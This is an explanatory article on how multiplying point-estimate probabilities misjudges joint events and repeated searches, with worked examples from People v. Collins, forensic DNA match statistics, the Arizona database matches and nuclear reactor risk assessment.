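# Multiplying Best Guesses: How Point Estimates Misjudge Joint Events and Repeated Searches

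## Why multiplying best guesses can mislead

A joint event, or conjunction, happens only if several steps or features are all present. For example, a new drug reaches patients only if it passes a small trial, then a large one, and then wins approval. People usually estimate the probability of such an event by giving each step a probability and multiplying, so three steps at 50% each give 12.5%.

A similar calculation applies to repeated searches, where at least one of many tries or candidates must succeed. If an oil company gives each of 100 wells a 1% chance of striking oil, it can raise 0.99 to the 100th power to get the chance that every well is dry. That chance is 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one strike.

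Both calculations use point estimates, which are single numbers that stand in for the whole range of values a quantity might have. A point estimate may be a mean, a median or a rough best guess. Under the right conditions the results are exact. Otherwise they are too low or too high, depending on how the steps or tries are related, which point estimate is used, and whether the question is "all of these" or "at least one of these". The best-known complaint is about results that are too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying moderate probabilities. The same arithmetic can also give results that are too high.

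### The chain rule

The probability that two events A and B both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

P(B|A) is a conditional probability: the probability of B given that A has happened. With more steps the pattern continues, and each new factor is the probability of the next step given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is the chain rule, and it has no exceptions. A forecaster who fills every slot with the right conditional probability makes no mistake by multiplying, however long the list. (The product is the probability that all the listed steps happen. If the outcome can also come about by some other route, that route needs its own probability on top.)

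Multiplying best guesses can mislead when the forecaster uses P(B) instead of P(B|A). The two are equal only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning A happened does not change the probability of B. A drug that has passed a small trial is more likely to pass a large one than a drug picked at random from the laboratory, so P(B) is too small in this case of positive dependence. Under negative dependence, success at one step makes the other less likely, and P(B) is too large.

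Correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how strongly two events go together. *regcorr* (2026), a paper on statistical software, gives the formula that links it to the joint probability. If the two events have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, then

P(A and B) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the plain product, and the second corrects for dependence. For two events at 50% each, the square root equals 0.25, so the joint probability is 37.5% with a correlation of 0.5, 25% with a correlation of zero, and 12.5% with a correlation of −0.5. The corresponding values of P(B|A) in the chain rule are 75%, 50% and 25%. The chance of at least one of the two events falls as the correlation rises, and is 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% in the same three cases.

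The correction matters most when the individual probabilities are small. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* explains that when two borrowers are each unlikely to default on their loans, the product of their default probabilities is tiny, so the correlation term makes up most of the probability that both default. If two events each have a probability of 1% and are independent, their joint probability is 0.01%. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.109%, almost eleven times as much.

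Software engineers have measured the error from multiplying failure rates as if failures were independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the versions will rarely fail together. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 human programmers cast doubt on that hope. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The study ran 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted the inputs on which two or more failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own measured rate, the count would have been about 115, but it was 429. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Voting still reduced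 the average number of failures from about 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the reduction would have been larger if the programs had failed independently.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the dependence can put limits on the answer. For k steps with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

max(p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1), 0) ≤ P(all k) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ).

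A chain of steps cannot be more probable than its least probable step, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from the chance that at least one step fails. The union bound, which *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) lists among its basic tools, caps the chance of at least one of several events at the sum of their probabilities. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at most (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ), and subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits it to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, in 1935.

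For "at least one" the limits are

max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(p₁ + … + pₖ, 1),

and *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both pairs.

If six steps each have a 90% chance, multiplying gives 53%, but the true chance that all six happen must lie between 40% and 90%. At 50% each, the product is 1.6% and the limits are zero and 50%, which hardly constrain the answer. Wise and Henrion (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, find the same pattern for two events, with the range of possible error growing as the probabilities approach 0.5. Forecasters tend to give moderate probabilities like these to steps they are unsure of.

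The limits also restrict the correlation, as *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) shows in an appendix. Two events with probabilities of 90% and 10% can be perfect opposites, with a correlation of −1. But their correlation cannot rise above 0.11, because their joint probability cannot exceed 10% and multiplying the two probabilities already gives 9%. A correlation that looks modest may therefore be the highest possible.

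Even if every pair of steps is independent, multiplying all their probabilities can give the wrong answer. Two fair coin tosses give an example with three events: the first coin lands heads, the second coin lands heads, and the coins land differently. Each event has probability 50% and any two are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%, but all three events can never happen together.

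Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a reasonable default for a forecaster who really knows nothing about how the steps are connected. Wise and Henrion compare several methods that early expert systems used to combine uncertain statements. Some, such as fuzzy set theory, in effect assume the highest possible correlation and take the smallest probability as the answer. Wise and Henrion contrast these with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what the forecaster has specified. Without data on correlation, the principle leads to independence, and so to multiplying the probabilities. But forecasters usually know something about the connections, for instance that the same ministry must carry out all five steps of a plan, and then this default no longer applies.

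### A chance, and uncertainty about that chance

So far each step has had one known probability, but forecasters are often unsure what the probability is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. If a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely, the forecast for a single toss is also 50%. But the probability of two heads in two tosses is (0.04 + 0.64)/2, or 34%, for the bent coin, compared with 25% for the fair one.

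Write X for the unknown chance of the first step, and Y for the unknown chance of the second step once the first has happened. E[X] is the mean of X over everything the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by how probable each value is. The forecaster's probability for both steps is then

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X tends to be high when Y is high, negative if X tends to be high when Y is low, and zero if the two uncertainties are independent.

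Suppose a bill must pass parliament and then achieve its aim, and each of these chances is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, so its mean is 50%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability that the bill passes and works is 25%, exactly the product of the means. Uncertainty alone, however wide, causes no error here. If both chances depend on how competent the government is, they are high together or low together, and the probability is 34%, so multiplying the means gives too low a figure. But suppose the chances depend instead on how bold the bill is, with a bold bill having a 20% chance of passing and an 80% chance of working, and a timid one the reverse. The probability is then 16% either way, and multiplying the means gives too high a figure.

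This is consistent with the chain rule. In the government example, the bill's passage is evidence of competence, so it raises the probability that the government is competent from 50% to 80% and the forecast for the second step from 50% to 68%. The chain rule uses that 68%, which gives a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.68, or 34%. A forecaster who keeps 50% for the second step has not updated on the first step's success.

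*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on multi-version programs, gives a small example of how large the error can be when failures are rare. A safety system runs two separately written programs and fails only if both fail. There are five kinds of input, some much harder than others, and the programs fail independently on any given input. Averaged over the inputs, each program fails with probability 0.0058, and squaring this gives 0.0000336 for a joint failure. The correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Almost all the failures occur on a few hard inputs, so the two programs' failures are dependent when the input is unknown. If one program fails, the input was probably hard and the other program has probably failed too.

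That model, by Eckhardt and Lee, gives both programs the same difficulty on each input, so the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two teams to work by different methods, so that an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other, and the covariance can be positive or negative. They computed a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson experimental data and a negative one from a second experimental data set. However, *Modelling software design diversity* describes the negative case as rather contrived and finds no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

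### One unknown rate behind every step or try

In the simplest kind of shared uncertainty, every step has the same unknown probability p of success. Given p, the steps are independent, so k of them all succeed with probability p^k. The forecaster's probability that all k succeed is the mean of p^k, or E[p^k]. Someone who uses the mean of p for each step and multiplies gets (E[p])^k instead.

For two steps the difference is the variance of p, since E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p). For longer chains the comparison relies on Jensen's inequality. A convex function is one whose graph bends upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. For any convex function f, the mean of f(p) is at least as large as f of the mean. The function p^k is convex between 0 and 1, because its slope never falls as p rises. Hence

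E[p^k] ≥ (E[p])^k.

For a search, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which is also convex. Its mean is at least (1 − E[p])^N, and subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

1 − E[(1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^N.

Shared uncertainty therefore makes the product of means too low for "all of these" and too high for "at least one of these".

Suppose the forecaster treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that the mean is 1/2. The chance that all six required steps succeed is then 1/7, or 14.3%, which is the area under the curve p^6. Multiplying the means gives 1/64, or 1.6%. The true chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 10/11, or 90.9%, while calculating from the mean gives 99.9%. The gap looks smaller in the second case, but the chance that all ten tries fail is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 when calculated from the mean.

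The chain rule also gives 1/7. The first step has a probability of 1/2. If it succeeds, high values of p become more likely, so the probability of the second step rises to 2/3. If that succeeds too, the third step has a probability of 3/4, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. The product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 is 1/7. A forecaster who uses 1/2 for all six steps ignores the evidence about p from earlier successes.

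Both errors arise because tries that depend on one unknown rate tend to succeed or fail together, which makes mixed results rarer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a batch of tries by an AI model in training, more variation in the success rate around a fixed mean can only lower the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure. With ten tries, that chance is 99.8% if the rate is known to be 1/2, but 81.8% if the rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

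Assuming a single unknown p is less restrictive than it may look. Call a series of tries exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable series behaves exactly like independent tries with an unknown p, a theorem that *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) restates. The two inequalities therefore apply whenever tries are exchangeable and could in principle go on for ever.

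In a short series of events, multiplying can err in the opposite direction. Suppose two candidates compete for one post, and exactly one of them will get it. Each has a 50% chance, and their order doesn't matter. No unknown p reproduces this case, because the chance that both succeed is zero and the chance that at least one does is 100%. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, which is too high, and a 75% chance that at least one does, which is too low.

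Multiplying best guesses can misjudge a search when the tries share the same uncertainty. If each of the 100 oil wells lies in a different region, and the forecaster's uncertainty about each region is independent of the others, then using the mean for each well gives the correct chance of at least one strike. But if all the wells tap the same basin, which either contains oil or does not, the hundredth well adds very little to that chance.

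### Mean or median

The results above apply to means, and the mean is the right number for a single event. If p is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, the fair odds for a bet on one try are those of a 50% chance. But people asked for a best guess may well give the value they consider typical, which is closer to the median, the value that p is equally likely to be above or below. The mean and median can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided.

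Suppose the chance of success on each try, p, is 0.1 with probability 0.4 and one in a million with probability 0.6, and there are 100 tries. A success is practically certain if p is 0.1 and very unlikely if p is one in a million, so the true chance of at least one success is about 40%. The mean of p is 0.04, and 100 tries at 4% each give a 98% chance of success. The median is one in a million, and 100 tries at that rate give a 0.01% chance. Two forecasters with the same information about p could therefore make opposite errors, one by using the mean and the other by using the median.

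The mean does give the correct expected number of successes, 100 × 0.04, or 4, which averages ten successes in the good case with practically none in the bad one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) remark in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using point estimates amounts to claiming complete certainty about the quantities. In their example of a galaxy with nine uncertain factors, point estimates give the correct expected number of inhabited stars, 100, but a badly wrong chance that the galaxy is empty.

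No other single value of p would correct the calculation in general, because the right value depends on the number of tries. For a single try it is 4%. For 100 tries it is about 0.5%, which gives the correct 40%, and for 1,000 tries it is about 0.05%. Nobody can choose the right value without first doing the full calculation.

A small shift in opinion can also turn an estimate based on the median from too low to too high. If the value 0.1 instead has a probability of 0.6, and one in a million has the remaining 0.4, the true chance of a success rises from 40% to 60%. But the median jumps from one in a million to 0.1, so the chance calculated from it jumps from 0.01% to more than 99.9%.

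The usual criticism of multiplying medians is that it underestimates the probability of joint events, even if all the uncertainties are independent. Suppose that a step has a chance of 1%, 10% or 100%, each equally likely. The median is 10% and the mean is 37%. For two such steps, the product of the medians is 1%, but the true joint probability is 0.37 × 0.37, or 13.7%. About four fifths of that probability comes from just one of the nine equally likely combinations, the one in which both chances are 100%. The median does not depend on how high the high values are, even though they contribute much of the joint probability.

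The same problem arises in physics simulations. *Phase transitions in two-dimensional random Potts models*, a work on disordered magnets, warns that events too rare to appear in a small sample can dominate the average of a product of random factors. The average then differs from the typical value, and a small sample shows only the typical value.

How the gap grows with the number of factors is easiest to see in the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. It often arises from multiplying random factors, as Gibert et al. (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, note. If its median is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, its mean is m × exp(σ²/2). Multiply k independent factors of this kind and the medians multiply exactly, but the mean of the product exceeds the product of the medians by exp(kσ²/2).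 With σ = 1, which puts about two thirds of the probability within a factor of 2.7 of the median, one factor has a mean 1.65 times its median. With six factors the ratio is 20. (A probability cannot exceed 1, so the log-normal can only approximate one, and only when the values are small.)

The rule can fail for chains of likely steps. If a step probably has a chance near 90% but might have a much lower one, the median lies above the mean, and the product of medians is too high. Suppose two steps have independent uncertainties, and each step's chance is 90% with probability 0.6 and 10% otherwise. The median chance is 90% and the mean is 58%, so multiplying the medians gives 81%, but the probability that both steps happen is 34%.

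### The direction of the error

The table gives the direction of the error in each case. "Positive" means success makes further success more likely and failure makes further failure more likely, and "negative" means the reverse. The last column applies when the medians are below the means, which is common when the probabilities are small and very uncertain.

| Question | Dependence between steps or tries | Result from means | Result from medians below the means |
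|---|---|---|---|
| All of these | None | Correct | Too low |
| All of these | Positive | Too low | Too low, by more |
| All of these | Negative | Too high | Either way |
| At least one of these | None | Correct | Too low |
| At least one of these | Positive | Too high | Either way |
| At least one of these | Negative | Too low | Too low, by more |

A search for a candidate with several features depends on both how likely one candidate is to have them all and how likely at least one such candidate is to turn up. Positive correlation among a candidate's features raises the chance of success, while positive correlation between candidates lowers it. Suppose a company needs someone with two skills, each of which 10% of applicants have, and 100 people apply. If the skills are independent, 1% of applicants have both, and the chance of finding at least one such person is 63%. If the skills have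 a correlation of 0.5, the share with both rises to 5.5% and the chance of success to 99.7%.

Correlation among the candidates lowers the chance of finding someone with both skills. Suppose the advertisement had a 10% chance of reaching the right profession, in which one person in ten has both skills, and that otherwise nobody suitable applied. The average share is still 1%, but the chance of finding someone drops to 10%.

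A single unknown can produce both effects. Suppose there is an equal chance that each skill is present in 20% of applicants or that both skills are absent from all of them. Within each case, the skills are independent. The mean for each skill is still 10%, and multiplying the means still gives 1% for the pair. The true mean share is 2%, the average of 4% (20% of 20%) in the first case and zero in the second. With 10 applicants, using the 1% figure gives a 10% chance of finding someone with both skills, which is below the true chance of 17%. With 100 applicants, it gives 63%, which is above the true chance of 49%.

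## People v. Collins and DNA matches: multiplying the frequency of traits

On 18 June 1964, somebody knocked a woman to the ground in an alley in the San Pedro area of Los Angeles and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who fitted this description. But the victim could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. The neighbour identified Malcolm at the trial but had been unsure at an earlier police line-up.

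The prosecutor tried to fill the gaps by multiplying. As the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) recounts, he called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events multiply. The instructor said he could not give a probability for a yellow car, so the prosecutor supplied the numbers himself:

- partly yellow car: 1/10
- man with a moustache: 1/4
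- woman with a ponytail: 1/10
- woman with blond hair: 1/3
- Black man with a beard: 1/10
- interracial couple in a car: 1/1,000

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor presented this as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, and added that the real figure was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both, but the court reversed Malcolm's conviction on appeal by six votes to one.

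### The court's objections

The Supreme Court of California found no evidence in the trial record for any of the six numbers. It doubted that anyone could ever collect such evidence, because nobody could say which cars and people might have been at the scene.

The court also found no proof that the traits were independent. Most men with beards probably have moustaches too, so 1/4 times 1/10 understates how many men have both. If every bearded man had a moustache, the share with both would be 1/10 instead of 1/40, and the product for all six traits would be 1 in 3 million. The court wrote that dependence would "inevitably" exaggerate the result, but only positive dependence does that.

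Even a correct frequency would not have measured the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The witnesses might have been wrong, or the driver might have worn a false beard. And the frequency of a description among couples in general is the probability that an innocent couple would match it, not the probability that a matching couple is innocent. Confusing the two is now called the prosecutor's fallacy.

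### The chance of a second matching couple

In an appendix, the court accepted the prosecutor's figure for the sake of argument and asked how likely it was that another couple had the same traits. Let p be the frequency of the combination and N the number of couples who might have been at the scene. If couples match independently of one another, the probability that none of them matches is (1 − p)^N. The probability that exactly one matches is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court divided the probability of more than one match by the probability of at least one:

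P(more than one | at least one) = [1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^N].

With 12 million couples and a frequency of 1 in 12 million, the expected number of matching couples is one. The probability of no match is then very close to 1/e, or 36.8%, where e is about 2.718, and the probability of exactly one match is practically the same. That leaves 26.4% for two or more. The answer is

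(1 − 2/e) / (1 − 1/e) = 0.264 / 0.632 = 41.8%,

which the Supreme Court of California gave as approximately 41%. So the prosecutor's own figure was compatible with a large chance that a second couple fitted the description.

The probability of a second match depends heavily on N, which the court admitted nobody could determine. The court wrote that N was more than several million and that the probability "soon exceeds" 40% at numbers of that size, but the formula gives 12% for 3 million couples and 23% for 6 million. It passes 40% only at about 11.4 million couples and reaches 69% at 24 million. Correcting the frequency for beards and moustaches changes the result more than any plausible difference in rounding. At a frequency of 1 in 3 million, the probability of a second match among 12 million couples is 93%.

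The condition "at least one" also raises a subtler problem. Weir (2007), in *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, reports the statisticians Balding and Donnelly's point that knowing somebody in a population has a set of traits is different from knowing that a particular person has them. A couple picked at random is twice as likely to match in a population with two matching couples as in an equally large population with only one. If a particular couple matches, the chance that at least one of the other 12 million also does is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, instead of the 42% found by assuming only that at least one couple matches.

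Neither figure is the probability that the Collinses were innocent. Weir shows how to calculate the probability of guilt from a DNA match, and the same method applies to couples. Suppose the description is accurate, there are N other couples, and each couple is equally likely to be guilty before the match. The probability that the matching couple is guilty is then 1/(1 + Np), where p is the frequency of the described traits. With 12 million other couples, this is 50% at the prosecutor's frequency and 20% at a frequency of 1 in 3 million.

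Other evidence would change these figures, because not all 12 million couples were equally likely suspects. Janet's employer testified that Malcolm had picked her up in San Pedro at about 11:30 that morning, around the time of the robbery. Malcolm also paid $35 in traffic fines the next day, and the two gave different accounts of where the money came from. The arithmetic shows that the match alone was far from enough to prove guilt, but it doesn't show that the couple were innocent.

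### How DNA evidence uses the product rule

Forensic scientists also multiply frequencies, but they can measure them. A DNA profile records which variants a person carries at several places in the genome, called markers. At each marker, a person inherits one variant from each parent. If a variant has frequency p and the two inherited variants are independent, a fraction p² of people carry two copies of it, and a fraction 2pq carry one copy of it and one of another variant with frequency q. If the markers are also independent of one another, the frequency of the whole profile is the product of the frequencies at each marker.

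The US National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) gives an example with eight markers, at each of which a person has two different variants, each with a frequency of 10%. An unrelated person has a 2% chance of matching at each marker, and multiplying across all eight gives about 1 in 39 trillion. For a first cousin, the chance at each marker is 4%, because cousins may inherit the same variants from their shared grandparents. A match at all eight markers is therefore 256 times as likely for a first cousin as for an unrelated person.

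People who are not close relatives can also share ancestry. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 2% in one half of a population and 8% in the other half, and that people have children only within their own half. Squaring the average frequency of 5% gives 0.25%, but the share of people with two copies is the average of 0.04% and 0.64%, or 0.34%. The difference is the variance of the frequency between the groups, as it was for two tries that depend on one unknown rate.

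In real data the effect is usually small. The National Research Council compared four white populations, three in Europe and one in Canada, at a highly variable marker. If people have children at random within each population, an average of 7.59% would have two copies of the same variant. Treating everyone as one population gives 7.45%.

### The theta correction

The correction for shared ancestry uses a number written as θ (theta). Roughly, it is the probability that two copies of a marker, drawn from the same subgroup, descend from a single ancestral copy. For a person with two copies of the same variant, the National Research Council recommended replacing p² with

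p² + p(1 − p)θ.

It considered 0.01 a cautious value of θ for the US population and suggested 0.03 for some small, isolated groups. If p is 0.05 and θ is 0.03, the frequency rises from 0.25% to 0.39%.

This formula gives the frequency of the pair of variants in the wider population. A different one applies if the suspect and the other possible culprits come from the same subgroup, for instance an isolated village. If the culprit has two copies of a variant, that is evidence that the variant is common in the village, and so the suspect is more likely to have it as well. For this case the council recommended a formula by Balding and Nichols:

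P(suspect has two copies | culprit has two copies) = [2θ + (1 − θ)p] × [3θ + (1 − θ)p] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

The formula applies the chain rule. Weir gives the probability that the next copy drawn is of a certain variant when all n previous draws were of that variant: [nθ + (1 − θ)p] / [1 + (n − 1)θ]. In the example, the culprit's two copies raise the probability for the suspect's first copy from 5% to 10.5%. If that copy is of the same variant, the probability for the second rises to 13.1%. Multiplying 10.5% by 13.1% gives about 1.4%, more than five times the 0.25% from squaring the average frequency.

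Experts disagreed about when to use the second formula. Balding and Nichols wanted to assume that the suspect and the culprit belonged to the same subgroup, even without direct evidence. The National Research Council thought this was unnecessarily cautious and would make the assumption only when there was good reason to. The choice can change the match probability substantially when a profile has several markers. In one of the council's examples, a four-marker profile has a match probability of 1 in 379 million in the white population under the plain product rule. If the suspect and the culprit share a subgroup, the probability is 1 in 120 million with θ at 0.01 and 1 in 20 million with θ at 0.03.

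Theta corrects the probability at each marker, but analysts still multiply those probabilities together. This is valid only if the markers are independent, which the council checked by comparing pairs of people in a large DNA database. Among white people, 33,131 pairs matched at two markers, close to the 33,013 the product rule predicted. But among American Indians, 2,320 pairs matched at two markers when the rule predicted 1,964, and 66 matched at three when it predicted 32. The council attributed the gap to differences between tribes. The excess was 18% for two markers and 106% for three, so a test on pairs of markers can miss much of the error in a longer product.

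In current US guidance, OSAC's *Forensic Autosomal STR DNA Statistical Analyses General Protocol* (2021) sets requirements for random match probabilities and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the suspect left the DNA, divided by how probable it is if somebody else did. For a simple match it is 1 divided by the match probability, so the village example gives a ratio of 73, compared with 400 from the uncorrected figure. SWGDAM, a group of North American forensic laboratory scientists, covers software that calculates likelihood ratios, including for mixtures of DNA from several people, in its *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results*.

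### The Arizona matches

In 2001 analysts in Arizona reported that two apparently unrelated people in the state's database of offenders matched at nine markers. They estimated the frequency of that nine-marker profile at 1 in 754 million, and the database held only about 65,000 profiles. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), a defence lawyer named Barlow subpoenaed a fuller search for a California case that also rested on a nine-marker match. The search found 122 pairs that matched at nine of the 13 markers in the standard US profile, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve.

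The search compared every profile with every other, so matches could be expected even if the product rule were accurate, though some commentators took these counts as proof that it was badly wrong. A database of 65,493 profiles contains about 2.14 billion pairs. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people has a just over 50% chance of including two who share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. Weir calculates that if every nine-marker profile had a frequency of 1 in 754 million, a database of this size would have a 94% chance of containing at least one match. That calculation covers one fixed set of nine markers, whereas the later search accepted matches at any nine of the 13, which can be chosen in 715 ways.

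The table compares the results with three predictions that assume the markers are independent and the database contains no relatives. *Arizona DNA Database Matches* (Brenner, 2007) gives the first. The other two come from simulations of a database with Arizona's approximate ethnic mix, in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies observed in large forensic databases?* (Mueller, 2008). The simulation in the last column also includes subgroups within each ethnic group.

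| Markers matched | Pairs found | Brenner | Mueller, no subgroups | Mueller, θ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 122 | 68 | 100 | 154 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 12 | 1 | 0.0006 | – | – |

Brenner's prediction for nine-marker matches is too low partly because he gives every marker the same chance of a match between unrelated people, 1 in 13.66, which is the geometric mean of the 13 separate chances. These range from about 1 in 36 to 1 in 5, and the markers most likely to match contribute most of the nine-marker matches. Using the 13 values Weir lists in the same calculation raises the prediction from 68 to a little over 100, close to Mueller's result.

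The number of pairs therefore explains most of the nine-marker matches, but only about four of the 20 ten-marker matches. Subgroups do not explain the rest either, since raising θ to 0.03 makes the expected number of matches too high at nine markers and still too low at ten.

Siblings are a better explanation. By Weir's figures, full siblings have a roughly 34% to 50% chance of matching at any one marker. At those rates, 2,000 pairs of siblings would on average produce about 45 matches at nine markers, 12 at ten and two at eleven. Those 2,000 pairs would be only about one in a million of the pairs in the database. Brenner also attributes the excess mainly to relatives, and reports that the pairs matching at eleven and twelve markers were supposedly siblings.

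Mueller found that neither siblings nor subgroups alone could account for the counts at both nine and ten markers, but the two together could do so with θ between 0.005 and 0.015 and roughly 1,600 to 2,500 pairs of siblings. Even in the best of these models, the probability of a result at least as unusual as Arizona's was only 9% to 12%. Mueller did not know how many siblings the database contained, and proposed checking a sample of several hundred people. He also wanted access to other states' databases, which officials had resisted giving. In *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches*, Kaye judged that claims of dramatic departures from the expected numbers were exaggerated, but agreed that researchers should have access to anonymised records to test them.

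We can infer little from the Arizona result about how often a search for one profile will turn up the wrong person. Such a search compares the crime-scene profile with each entry once, making 65,493 comparisons instead of 2.14 billion. If the profile has a frequency of 1 in 754 million and nobody in the database is related to the culprit, the chance of a coincidental match is about 1 in 11,500. The culprit's brother or sister is far more likely to match. Weir puts the chance that two full siblings match at all 13 markers at about 5 in a million, compared with 2 in 100 trillion for unrelated people. The National Research Council recommended testing the DNA of any of a suspect's relatives who might have committed the crime.

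## Reactor safety: several parts with the same uncertain failure rate

Nuclear engineers multiply probabilities in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents would damage a reactor's core. They start with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and assign each a yearly frequency. They then look for the component failures that would turn each event into core damage. A cut set is an initiating event combined with just enough failures to damage the core.

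Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the break damages the core only if valve A and valve B both fail to open. If each valve fails one time in 1,000, the frequency of this cut set is

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001 per year,

or once in 100 million years. A computer program does the same for a large number of cut sets and adds up the results to get the core-damage frequency. Each cut set is therefore an "all of these" question, and core damage as a whole is an "at least one of these" question. Adding the frequencies counts some accidents twice, because two cut sets can occur together, but this is rare enough to ignore in most cases.

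### One failure rate for two valves

The figure of 1 in 1,000 usually comes from pooled records of many similar valves, so if it is too low for valve A, it is also too low for valve B. Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to it in their 1981 paper *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*.

The failure of valve A is evidence that valves of this type are less reliable than the engineers thought, even if the valves do not affect each other physically.

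The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, advises in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) that the point estimates in a PRA should be means. Multiplying these means gives the correct mean for a cut set if the data behind them are independent. If two components get their failure rate from the same data, the product is too low, as it is for any steps that share one unknown rate.

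### The size of the error

Analysts often describe an uncertain failure probability with a log-normal distribution and state its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. In a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the error factor is therefore exp(1.645s), and

s = ln(error factor) / 1.645.

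Let q be the failure probability and m its median. The mean of q is m × exp(s²/2). The chance that k components of this type all fail is the mean of q^k. Raising q to the power k multiplies its logarithm by k, so q^k is also log-normal, with median m^k and standard deviation ks. Its mean is m^k × exp(k²s²/2). Multiplying the k separate means gives only m^k × exp(ks²/2). The correct figure is larger by a factor of

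exp(k(k − 1)s²/2),

which is exp(s²) for two components and exp(3s²) for three.

Suppose the valves' mean failure probability is 1 in 1,000 with an error factor of 10. Then s is 1.4 and exp(s²) is 7.1, so the probability that both valves fail is 7.1 in a million instead of 1 in a million. In the chain rule, learning that valve A has failed raises the probability that valve B fails from 0.1% to 0.71%. An analyst who multiplied the medians would get 0.14 in a million, about 50 times too low.

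The chance that at least one valve fails drops only from 0.1999% to 0.1993%, because it is the sum of the two separate chances minus the small chance that both fail. When failures are rare, sharing an uncertain failure rate greatly changes the chance that all the parts fail but has little effect on the chance that at least one does.

The factor grows quickly with the error factor. For two components, it is 1.6 at an error factor of 3 and 72 at an error factor of 30. The highest values need some caution because a log-normal distribution allows values of q above 1, which are impossible for a probability. If the mean is 1 in 1,000 and the error factor is 30, about two fifths of the corrected figure comes from these impossible values. The factor of 72 is reliable only for components that are much less likely to fail.

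### Sampling the shared rate once

PRA programs can make the correction by simulation. In each run, the program draws a value for every uncertain quantity from that quantity's distribution and calculates the core-damage frequency. It then averages the frequencies from many runs. EPRI advises drawing a shared failure rate once per run and using that value for every component it applies to.

A simple example shows why this works. Suppose the valves' failure probability is either 0.0001 or 0.0019, with equal chances, so that the mean is again 0.001. If the program draws a separate value for each valve, a high value for one is often paired with a low value for the other. The average product over many runs is then 1 in a million, the same as multiplying the means, so the simulation has corrected nothing. If the program draws one value and uses it for both valves, the product is either 0.01 or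 3.61 in a million, averaging 1.81 in a million.

The number of simulation runs also matters. With a log-normal failure rate, half of the chance that two components both fail comes from rates more than 2s standard deviations above the median on a log scale, where s is the standard deviation of the rate's logarithm. At an error factor of 10, about one run in 390 draws such a rate. At an error factor of 30, only about one in 56,000 does, so a simulation of 10,000 runs would probably contain none and would give an average that is much too low.

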